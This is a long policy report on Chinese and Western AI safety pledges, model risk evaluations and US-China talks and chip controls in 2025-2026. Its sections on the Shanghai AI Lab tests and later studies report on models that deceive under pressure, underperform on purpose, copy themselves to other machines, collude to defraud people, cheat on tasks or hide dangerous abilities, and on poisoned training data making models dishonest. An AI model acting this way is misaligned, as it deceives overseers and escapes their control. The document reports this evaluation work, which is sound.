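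In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a safety pledge from China's AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the text closely mirrors the Seoul pledge. The last of the six promises in the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* concerns frontier research. Under it, companies agree to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots and to share their findings with the public.

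The commitments were reissued under CnAISDA's name at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the best-known Chinese developer abroad, did not sign, and AI Frontiers gives no reason. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

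The most detailed later comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies from A to F.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
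| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. According to the index, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba were largely due to the reviewers taking Chinese regulation into account. The reviewers called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". Z.ai was nevertheless the most open of the three and the only one to answer the institute's questionnaire.

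The index has its own biases. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement that the institute itself organised in 2025. The reviewers also relied mainly on public information, so they could not always tell whether a company was careless or just secretive.

Western companies did better at publishing safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies, while the Seoul commitments eventually had twenty signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked twelve safety policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with about a third of the available points, and the median was 18 per cent. One criterion was whether a company stated the maximum risk it was willing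 to accept.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The index also ranked Mistral, the French company that signed at Seoul, below DeepSeek. The Chinese companies did fail to publish frameworks, but a published framework is weak evidence that a company would pause.

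### How Shanghai AI Lab tests for danger

The most thorough Chinese safety work has come from a state-backed laboratory rather than the companies. The framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025 assesses each danger by where people use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and what the model can do. For example, hacking skill is more worrying in a model that criminals can run on anonymous servers than in one that requires a monitored login.

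The framework sets yellow lines below its red lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, release or both.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied this scheme to 18 Chinese and Western models.

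| Danger | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out whole attacks | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
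| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developers' aims while pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents defrauding people | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion.

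The green result for uncontrolled research is less reassuring than it looks because the test measured hidden aims, not the ability to do AI research. A highly capable research agent with no hidden aims could keep a green result while its developer handed it more and more of the work.

The laboratory's capability ranking also needs careful interpretation, because it scores models only relative to others in the study. For each benchmark, it rescales a model's result by the formula (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score). On a set of graduate-level science questions, the lowest score was 25.2, the highest was 77.8 and DeepSeek's R1 model scored 69.7, so R1 gets 44.5 ÷ 52.6, or about 0.85. If a new model scored 90, R1's figure would fall to 0.69 even though R1 had not changed. The ranking is useful for comparing models released at about the same time, but it cannot show whether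 any of them is dangerous.

### Borrowed methods and new ones

Many of the laboratory's testing tools came from the West. It ran its general tests of agents on Inspect, software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, and took hacking puzzles from CyBench, a set of forty professional-level tasks. The yellow line also draws on Western work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out Zhou Bowen's diagonal "law", presents the line as an extension of Anthropic's policy of tightening safeguards as models become more capable. The line also closely resembles the early-warning thresholds that the scientists had proposed in Venice three months earlier.

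The laboratory has since added more of its own methods. In a February 2026 update under the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. They expanded PACEbench, their test of complete cyberattacks, to 32 simulated environments. They also set attacking AI systems against defending ones so that the defenders would learn to repair weaknesses.

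They also study "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits from its own memory or from tools it has made. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. The researchers had more success with a training method that made models harder to manipulate, cutting shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62 per cent without reducing their general abilities. In another experiment, they found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of its training examples were bad.

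In tests up to the end of January, Liu and colleagues found that models quickly solved easy and medium hacking puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major software and written working attacks without human guidance.

The Shanghai evaluations leave out politically sensitive answers, which Chinese regulators insist on treating as a danger. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes this omission in the 2025 report, which the laboratory published in English. The evaluations are therefore good evidence of what the laboratory's scientists worry about, but not of what a Chinese company must do before releasing a model.

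Other Chinese institutions have taken up similar tests. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing published its own benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). According to AI Safety in China, the state academy that once gave results only for hallucination added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in an earlier round the academy rated two of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as high risk and nine as medium risk. Companies choose whether to register for these assessments.

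Concordia AI also compares models from 15 developers over time. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it found that the highest level on its risk index had risen within a year by 31 per cent for cyberattack and 50 per cent for loss of control. Risk levels stayed low for the GPT and Claude models, while those for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose early and then fell in some areas. By August 2026, Concordia AI was reporting severalfold increases using a new version of its monitoring platform.

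### Company practice in late 2026

Some companies did more after the index's cutoff in June. In August Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of the danger of misuse. Selected security partners tested it first, then more users got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November Z.ai and Concordia AI issued guidance on releases of this kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai zones to models that anyone can download.

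Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because developers cannot check users or block requests once the weights are public. They also want developers to try removing the model's safety training before release, since someone else will do it afterwards. They say a model in the yellow zone should get only a restricted or staged release, and one in the red zone should not be released until its developer has reassessed it.

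This was the closest Z.ai had come to the framework it promised in Seoul. But Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to developers in general. The document does not commit Z.ai to suspending a release, nor does it name anyone at the company with the power to order a suspension. Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear to have published their own frameworks by early December.

ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety ranks alongside the company's main AI research unit, but it may be a smaller step than its name suggests. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its tasks as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Good data can make a model safer, but preparing it is different from testing whether the model deceives its overseers. Concordia AI's newsletters from October mention limits on hacking in Moonshot's Kimi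 and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating on their tasks. Companies also face some pressure from regulation. Measures that ten state bodies issued in April require them to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to AI Safety in China.

In Z.ai's guidance, Tse and colleagues keep the Shanghai red lines for loss of control, the risk scientists have stressed most in their dialogues. But they leave it out of their analysis of how open release changes the risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Open release is a concern even without new evidence, because Z.ai could no longer apply the Oxford scientists' shutdown rule to GLM-5.3 after publishing the model's weights.

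## What Western governments and researchers learned about China

Western researchers learned about Chinese concern over AI safety mostly through translations and summaries, much as Chinese readers learned about Western safety arguments. Awareness of the Chinese concern spread further among specialists than among politicians.

In 2022, Western researchers had reason to think China did not share their worry about extreme risks from AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Colville in September 2024 that two years earlier, people in China had sometimes discussed AI safety in private, but it had little place in policy or even mainstream science. His view changed when prominent Chinese computer scientists began speaking publicly about AI safety in 2023, and again after the Third Plenum.

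The belief that China doesn't care about AI safety and will never slow down has persisted even though the facts behind it no longer hold. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, thinks it ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy. Someone proposes a rule or a pause, and someone else answers "but China". ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes a rival claim, that China is now "safety-pilled", which returns once or twice a year, usually after a speech by Xi. It presents both claims as misleading.

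### How the news travelled

The scientists' dialogues (IDAIS) let Western readers verify, without knowing Chinese, that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a text about existential risk. The dialogues also helped Sheehan explain to Colville what newer Chinese policy documents meant by "AI safety". He said the term referred to the kind of risks the dialogues discussed, AI escaping human control or catastrophes on a very large scale, and not to deepfakes.

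Other sources gave more detail. Sheehan published an annotated English translation of Xi's Shanghai speech on the day Xi gave it in July 2026, and Labenz later read three passages from it on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Brian Tse of Concordia AI had been a guest on the podcast in October 2025, in the episode *Chinese AI*.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also covers appointments that few foreigners would notice. In 2026 it reported that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab would chair a new AI safety group at TC260, the standards committee. One of the vice-chairs came from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A foreign official could learn more from that list than from most speeches, because it showed that a scientist whose laboratory tests for loss of control would help write standards alongside the police.

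### What Jack Clark said

In May 2026 Singer cited Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations as evidence that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". He added that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called the results similar to Anthropic's own findings.

Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 422*, the 28 July issue of his newsletter, that the laboratory's findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". He saw "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks it chose to study and those covered in the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish with new models. He also considered two of the experiments poorly constructed. He thought the one on lying under pressure mostly measured flattery, and the one on deliberate underperformance mostly measured how well a model follows its prompt.

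The laboratory borrowed many of its tools from the West, which explains some of the resemblance. For one danger, it adopted an experimental set-up from Anthropic and Redwood Research. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that Chinese scientists would have arrived at the same list on their own.

Clark thought well of Chinese safety work but also supported the race to build powerful AI. A month before the newsletter, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America could win that race, and that winning was necessary but not sufficient. Singer wants talks about extreme risks but opposes easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Both men accept that China has safety concerns, but they are no less worried about its power.

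### Visitors to China

Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 to test the "but China" argument. He paid for the trip himself, though Anthropic sponsors his podcast. He promised anonymity to the people he met, so nobody can check what they told him.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* begins by conceding that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, but it attributes most of the American advantage to OpenAI and Anthropic. It relies on Concordia AI's comparison of 47 models and on work by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which tests how easily users can get round a model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar pattern.

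Labenz also attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. Speakers said the hub was modelled on research centres in Berkeley and London, and the slides credited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. He could find no English-language coverage of the event. A large Chinese technology company was using an AI agent to compile a daily report on the American safety debate. According to Concordia AI's database, Chinese researchers were producing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023.

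Chinese AI safety researchers differ somewhat from what Americans expect. Labenz asked a professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they did not, and asked whether Americans really did that. Chinese technology media had covered "AI 2027" widely, but the professor said colleagues did not read it and called it "too political".

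Money is part of the explanation. In the West, a few rich donors paid for much of the early safety research, often at independent non-profits. China has hundreds of billionaires, but its 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the Party's leadership, and ChinaTalk finds that independent safety groups have almost no funding. Most of the work takes place in universities and state laboratories instead. Western observers who look for a Chinese non-profit like METR will therefore underestimate how many scientists are worried. If they rely on Xi's speeches, they will probably overestimate how many people can work on the problem full-time.

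Labenz returned with a better understanding of why Chinese officials tolerate open weights. They seem to believe they could withdraw a dangerous model inside China by pressuring cloud companies, removing it from download sites and finding unregistered operators by their electricity use. He thinks this might work there. No other government could do it, however, so even if China partly reversed a release at home, it would be permanent elsewhere.

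Hosts also shape what visitors see. In May 2026 a group of American and British AI experts spent nine days at companies including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by one of the group, warns that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. An anonymous source told the *Beijing News* that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The trip was mainly about technology, but hosts can try just as hard to impress visitors who they know care about safety, so published tests and papers are more reliable evidence than conversation.

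### Two Chinese scholars on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders convened a discussion of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol, with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two of China's best-known advocates of AI safety, took part online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

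Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative." He acknowledged that the countries were rivals but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). The article describes the race as the dominant view in both American parties.

Much of the reaction was about the guests' nationality and employers. The investor Marc Andreessen joined Bessent in criticising the invitation. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders' concerns but thought them overstated, and would not discuss them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Fox News, which collected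 several of these responses, called the two scholars "Chinese AI governance officials".

The label is misleading because both men are academics, but they do have links to the state through advisory committees. Those links also make them worth talking to, since a Chinese scientist with no access to government could tell senators less about official thinking and relay less back to officials. Harrigan was therefore likely to be suspicious of any Chinese expert who was useful to Sanders.

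Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Some American safety campaigners were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and works with conservative audiences, told Axios that Washington should talk to China, but "from a position of strength".

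The event had a friendlier reception in China. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, presented it as a joint warning. According to AI Frontiers, a prominent Chinese commentary reprinted on several sites stressed Sanders' fears and the idea of a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Alarm over Mythos probably did more than the panel to bring about the official talks announced in May of that year.

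### Why the race argument survives

The old belief reappeared in September 2026, in an essay where Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, partly because projects linked to the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

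Chinese companies' weaker safeguards and missing safety frameworks give this some support, but the contrast with careful Americans is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

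Amodei's second reason is that Chinese projects, even if they avoid the alignment risks, could give Beijing the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. An American who accepts this will fear a careful Chinese laboratory at least as much as a reckless one, since the careful one is more likely to produce a weapon that works. Dialogues can persuade Americans that Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI, but they can do much less to ease fears about how China would use AI that it does control.

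Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the argument incomplete. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since a country with a better model still has to build drones and train the units that fly them. He also points out that Amodei expects advanced AI to threaten human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey its government. A large American lead might also tempt Beijing to act before the lead became permanent.

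Better information may not settle the matter either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that several people in Washington said a bigger lead over China would make them comfortable with a slower pace. When Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, but people keep finding other signs that China is about to win. One is the return of Chinese researchers from abroad, though 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks the problem has more to do with anxiety than capability.

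Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. China does restrict its own AI developers, although opponents of new American rules often say it has no comparable restrictions. In 2023, Chinese companies with chatbots ready to launch had to wait about six months while officials wrote standards, according to Labenz, and a new service still has to pass a provincial review and then a national one. Sheehan had thought the internet regulator was easing off, until entrepreneurs at the 2024 Shanghai conference told him that it was constantly testing their models and changing its mind about which outputs to allow.

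The claim is closer to the truth for extreme risks because, as Gizmodo notes, the main frameworks in both countries are voluntary. The United States would not be catching up with China if it regulated those risks, but developers in both countries would also face other burdens.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. This describes the Chinese position more exactly than either "unconcerned" or "safety-pilled".

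### Opinion and official experience

The evidence on Western attitudes to cooperation is thin. Kimmel's small sample of insiders favoured cooperation. A freelance policy adviser's letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), describes a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats. The adviser concedes that the study dealt with the public, not leaders. If the finding holds for AI, Amodei's language about China makes it harder to win support for his own proposal for global coordination.

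None of this measures whether the dialogues changed Western opinion. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions of participants and similar people who did not attend, before and after a meeting. Even then, DeepSeek's models and the Hugging Face break-in would have changed opinions in both groups.

Former officials have said more about what the United States could learn from talks with China than about what it has learned. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility" into where China is going with AI and into its successes and failures. The Geneva talks had provided little of that visibility, and the Americans there learned about China's negotiating priorities rather than its models. Chhabra (2025), who helped lead the American delegation and later joined Anthropic,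 told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States.

The early Brookings–Tsinghua memos on how AI systems fail are a better example of learning about weaknesses, and each side chose to write its own. Chu made a more one-sided case for dialogue. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that she warned that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese engineer who read that would have good reason to leave the most useful failures out of the next memo.

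## Whether the talks serve either side

Jeannette Chu wanted to keep talking to China partly to find its weaknesses. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing also enters such talks looking for advantages. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to end contact altogether. The disagreement is over what talks can achieve while the two countries compete, and whether American chips should be linked to the talks.

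### Pressure first

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, McGuire argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He thinks China's leaders worry less about a terrorist with a dangerous model than about falling further behind the United States, and that they see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up. His main evidence is that the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about export controls. He also expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

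Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April, heard the same view in person. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied.

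McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China kept its side of a bargain. It could wait for a disaster to frighten both governments into cooperating, as the Cuban missile crisis did, leading within nine months to the first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead, which he put at eight months, grew to eighteen or twenty-four. He prefers the last option, with narrow safety talks alongside it. He reasons that if China were that far behind, American AI would alarm it enough that it would want limits on that AI and accept some on its own AI. It would then comply for fear that the US would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

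The weak point in McGuire's plan is its assumption that the United States would still want a bargain once it had such a lead. In September Trump put the lead at a year or more and drew the opposite conclusion. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. The plan would also make the talks harder. If Washington wanted to discuss safety while more than doubling its lead, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that safety was the purpose.

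Pressure may also push China to replace American chips sooner. Chinese products already made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the country in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). But because that market is restricted, even a large share of it can be a small amount of computing power. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so tighter controls could still hurt China for years.

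### Tests on the agenda, chips off it

Scott Singer accepts most of McGuire's account of Geneva but thinks it is a poor guide to 2026, because China now does serious safety research of its own. He compares AI testing to crash-testing cars, but AI developers mostly lack the agreed tests that carmakers have. A model also changes after its release, as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Neither government has solved these problems, so Singer thinks both can gain by comparing how they run tests. He wants American officials to work with the leading developers so that nobody gives away secrets by accident, while remembering that the companies have interests of their own.

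Writing for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make a similar case. They object to McGuire's picture of the dialogue as a negotiation that should eventually produce limits on both countries. They would rather have government specialists meet regularly to share how they measure and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade concessions. They also consider Paul Triolo's idea of using the dialogue to define red lines on cyber operations and model theft too ambitious for the next phase.

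Bessent holds a similar view. In November he said the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce the risks, The Straits Times reported.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, China's open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. Pressing China to restrict its open models, for example, would look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry, especially since Washington encourages open models at home. Access is just as sensitive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use the Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

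A Chinese delegate could reasonably find this agenda one-sided, because it leaves out the subjects China has the most to complain about. The Fudan researchers call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI dialogues. A Chinese bank might also wonder why its engineers should discuss cyber defence with people who will not let them use the best defensive tool. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the governments can discuss export controls elsewhere, and that a meeting about everything would probably fail as the Geneva talks did. That is a good reason to keep chips off the agenda, but Chinese officials will still have them in mind.

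### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judges that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, so he proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would be domestic, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

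Under a treaty, for example, American agencies would test whether AI models can help someone design a new pathogen, partly because China had promised to do the same. If the two countries acted in parallel without a treaty, each would test because an outbreak could kill its own people, so the United States would have no reason to stop if China did.

Contact between American and Chinese testers would improve each country's work. An American tester who found that models were hiding an ability to help with bioweapons could warn Chinese testers, who could check their own models for the same behavior. The warning would protect Americans too, since a pathogen can cross borders and anyone can download most Chinese models. One evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did, according to Tech Policy Press. Sheehan thinks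 Americans could also learn from China, particularly from its experience of registering and testing models, without copying its controls on speech.

Contact would also show each government how the other handles the risks. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is ignoring safety in order to win, and will feel more pressure to hurry. He does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says China takes a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. Americans would then be somewhat more confident about how well Chinese officials understand the risks, but not about their intentions.

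Self-interest alone may not lead each country to adopt enough safeguards. A safeguard that delays a developer by a week is worth having whatever its rivals do, but a government might accept a six-month delay only if the other country did the same. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Li Yan described, and acting in parallel does not solve it. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

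His proposal also depends on both governments wanting to act at home. Two months after he published it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". If neither country does much about safety, they will have little to compare.

### What Chinese scholars ask for

The proposals Chinese scholars published around the May summit are closer to the American ones than either side's rhetoric suggests. Singer could accept nearly all of what Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed, for example. According to Concordia AI's summary, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as how to evaluate models and tell each other about incidents. She also suggested that the two countries run exercises on AI risks together or side by side.

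Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 Lima sentence about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, taking it to the United Nations, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks China and the United States need to agree on red lines within those systems. These would begin to fill the gaps in the Lima sentence. Sun also wants the two governments to discuss jobs, climate change and public health, a much longer agenda than Xiao's.

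Cai Cuihong of Fudan demands a reciprocal exchange and refuses reviews that Washington alone has defined. Her other conditions are that the talks stay with high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and that "security" not become a reason to restrict cloud services, scientific exchange or researchers' freedom to move between countries. She also insists that developing countries have a place in global rules.

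Reciprocity is hard to achieve because, as Sheehan points out, research on frontier safety has deeper roots in the United States, so an equal exchange of testing methods would probably benefit China more at first. Cai's last condition also makes the others harder to meet, because officials will say less about nuclear command or recent break-ins as more governments join the talks. She could avoid this by keeping sensitive exchanges between two countries and taking general rules to the UN.

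These scholars write for a policy community in which many people doubt American motives. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says that China suspects American safety rhetoric is a means to "lock it in second place". Some American remarks encourage the suspicion. Bessent, for example, spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and spreading them around the world. The Fudan researchers took this to mean that the United States wants to write everyone's rules. Trump has a similar suspicion about the Chinese. After the September summit he said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading".

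Dong gives the most useful Chinese answer to this because it does not require settling the question of motives. She notes that access to Mythos followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records, and she proposes evidence that outsiders can check for themselves. Independent testers could repeat a developer's tests. Tamper-evident records could show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography could prove that an event took place without revealing the model's weights.

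McGuire, by contrast, says that any agreement imposing real limits on China would be impossible to verify. Dong concedes much of this, so she wants continuous checks that assume someone will try to cheat. Her case is strongest for the modest claims that Bucknall and colleagues considered easiest to verify, such as how much computing power a developer used. McGuire is still right that no one could verify a promise that a model will never deceive its operators.

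### Chips for safety

Singer, Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject a chips-for-safety deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. The deal's appeal is that chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer, since Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI.

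McGuire objects that the deal would help China catch up and leave the United States dependent on Chinese goodwill. Sheehan's objection is about safety. New dangers keep appearing, so developers have to keep looking for them, and he doubts that anyone will do this well as a "half-hearted concession" to another country. If Chinese officials want to discuss only such a deal, he would leave the talks.

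Beijing's half of the bargain would also be much harder to check than Washington's. Suppose Washington allowed the sale of 100,000 chips and Beijing promised that its developers would test their models for deception. Chinese buyers could count the chips on delivery, but American officials might need a year to find out whether the tests were any good, and by then Chinese developers would have been training models on the chips for months. Washington could limit its losses by allowing delivery in batches, but it would still have to judge the tests before each batch.

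A defender of the trade could reply that Washington already exchanges chips for money. Under rules from January 2026, Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the best, if the chips pass through the United States for testing and the American government gets a share of the revenue. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 each, or some 750,000 in all. If Washington accepts money for chips, it seems odd to rule out accepting safety commitments. The best answer is that a government can verify a payment more easily than a safety commitment.

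The H200 also raises doubts about whether Beijing would want the trade. By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. The Fudan researchers partly blame American licensing, but also describe Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips during testing, and a reluctance to recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. A chips-for-safety deal would add more conditions, and they write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

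### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed some of the gaps that McGuire had complained about. A new rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion to China. It also sets new requirements for foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

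Rediff's *China slams US chip curbs ahead of Trump's APEC summit visit* (2026) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials, however, thought Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly. Each government could therefore believe that the other had broken the bargain first.

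Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI in the same week that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Chinese officials left chips out of their account of the meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions within Trump's administration and sees Trump as its best chance of stopping more. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the administration designed the rule to calm an American scandal over Nvidia without antagonising China too much.

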